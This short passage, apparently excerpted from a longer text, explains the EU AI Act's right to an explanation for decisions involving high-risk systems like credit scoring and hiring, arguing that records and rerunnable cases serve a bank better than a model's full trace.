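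The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions in which certain high-risk systems play a part, such as those for credit scoring and hiring. The organization that used the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A person there may have overruled the model or relied on other evidence, and the model's trace would not show this. A bank choosing between two products would therefore gain more from good records and an easy way to rerun cases than from access to the model's full trace.
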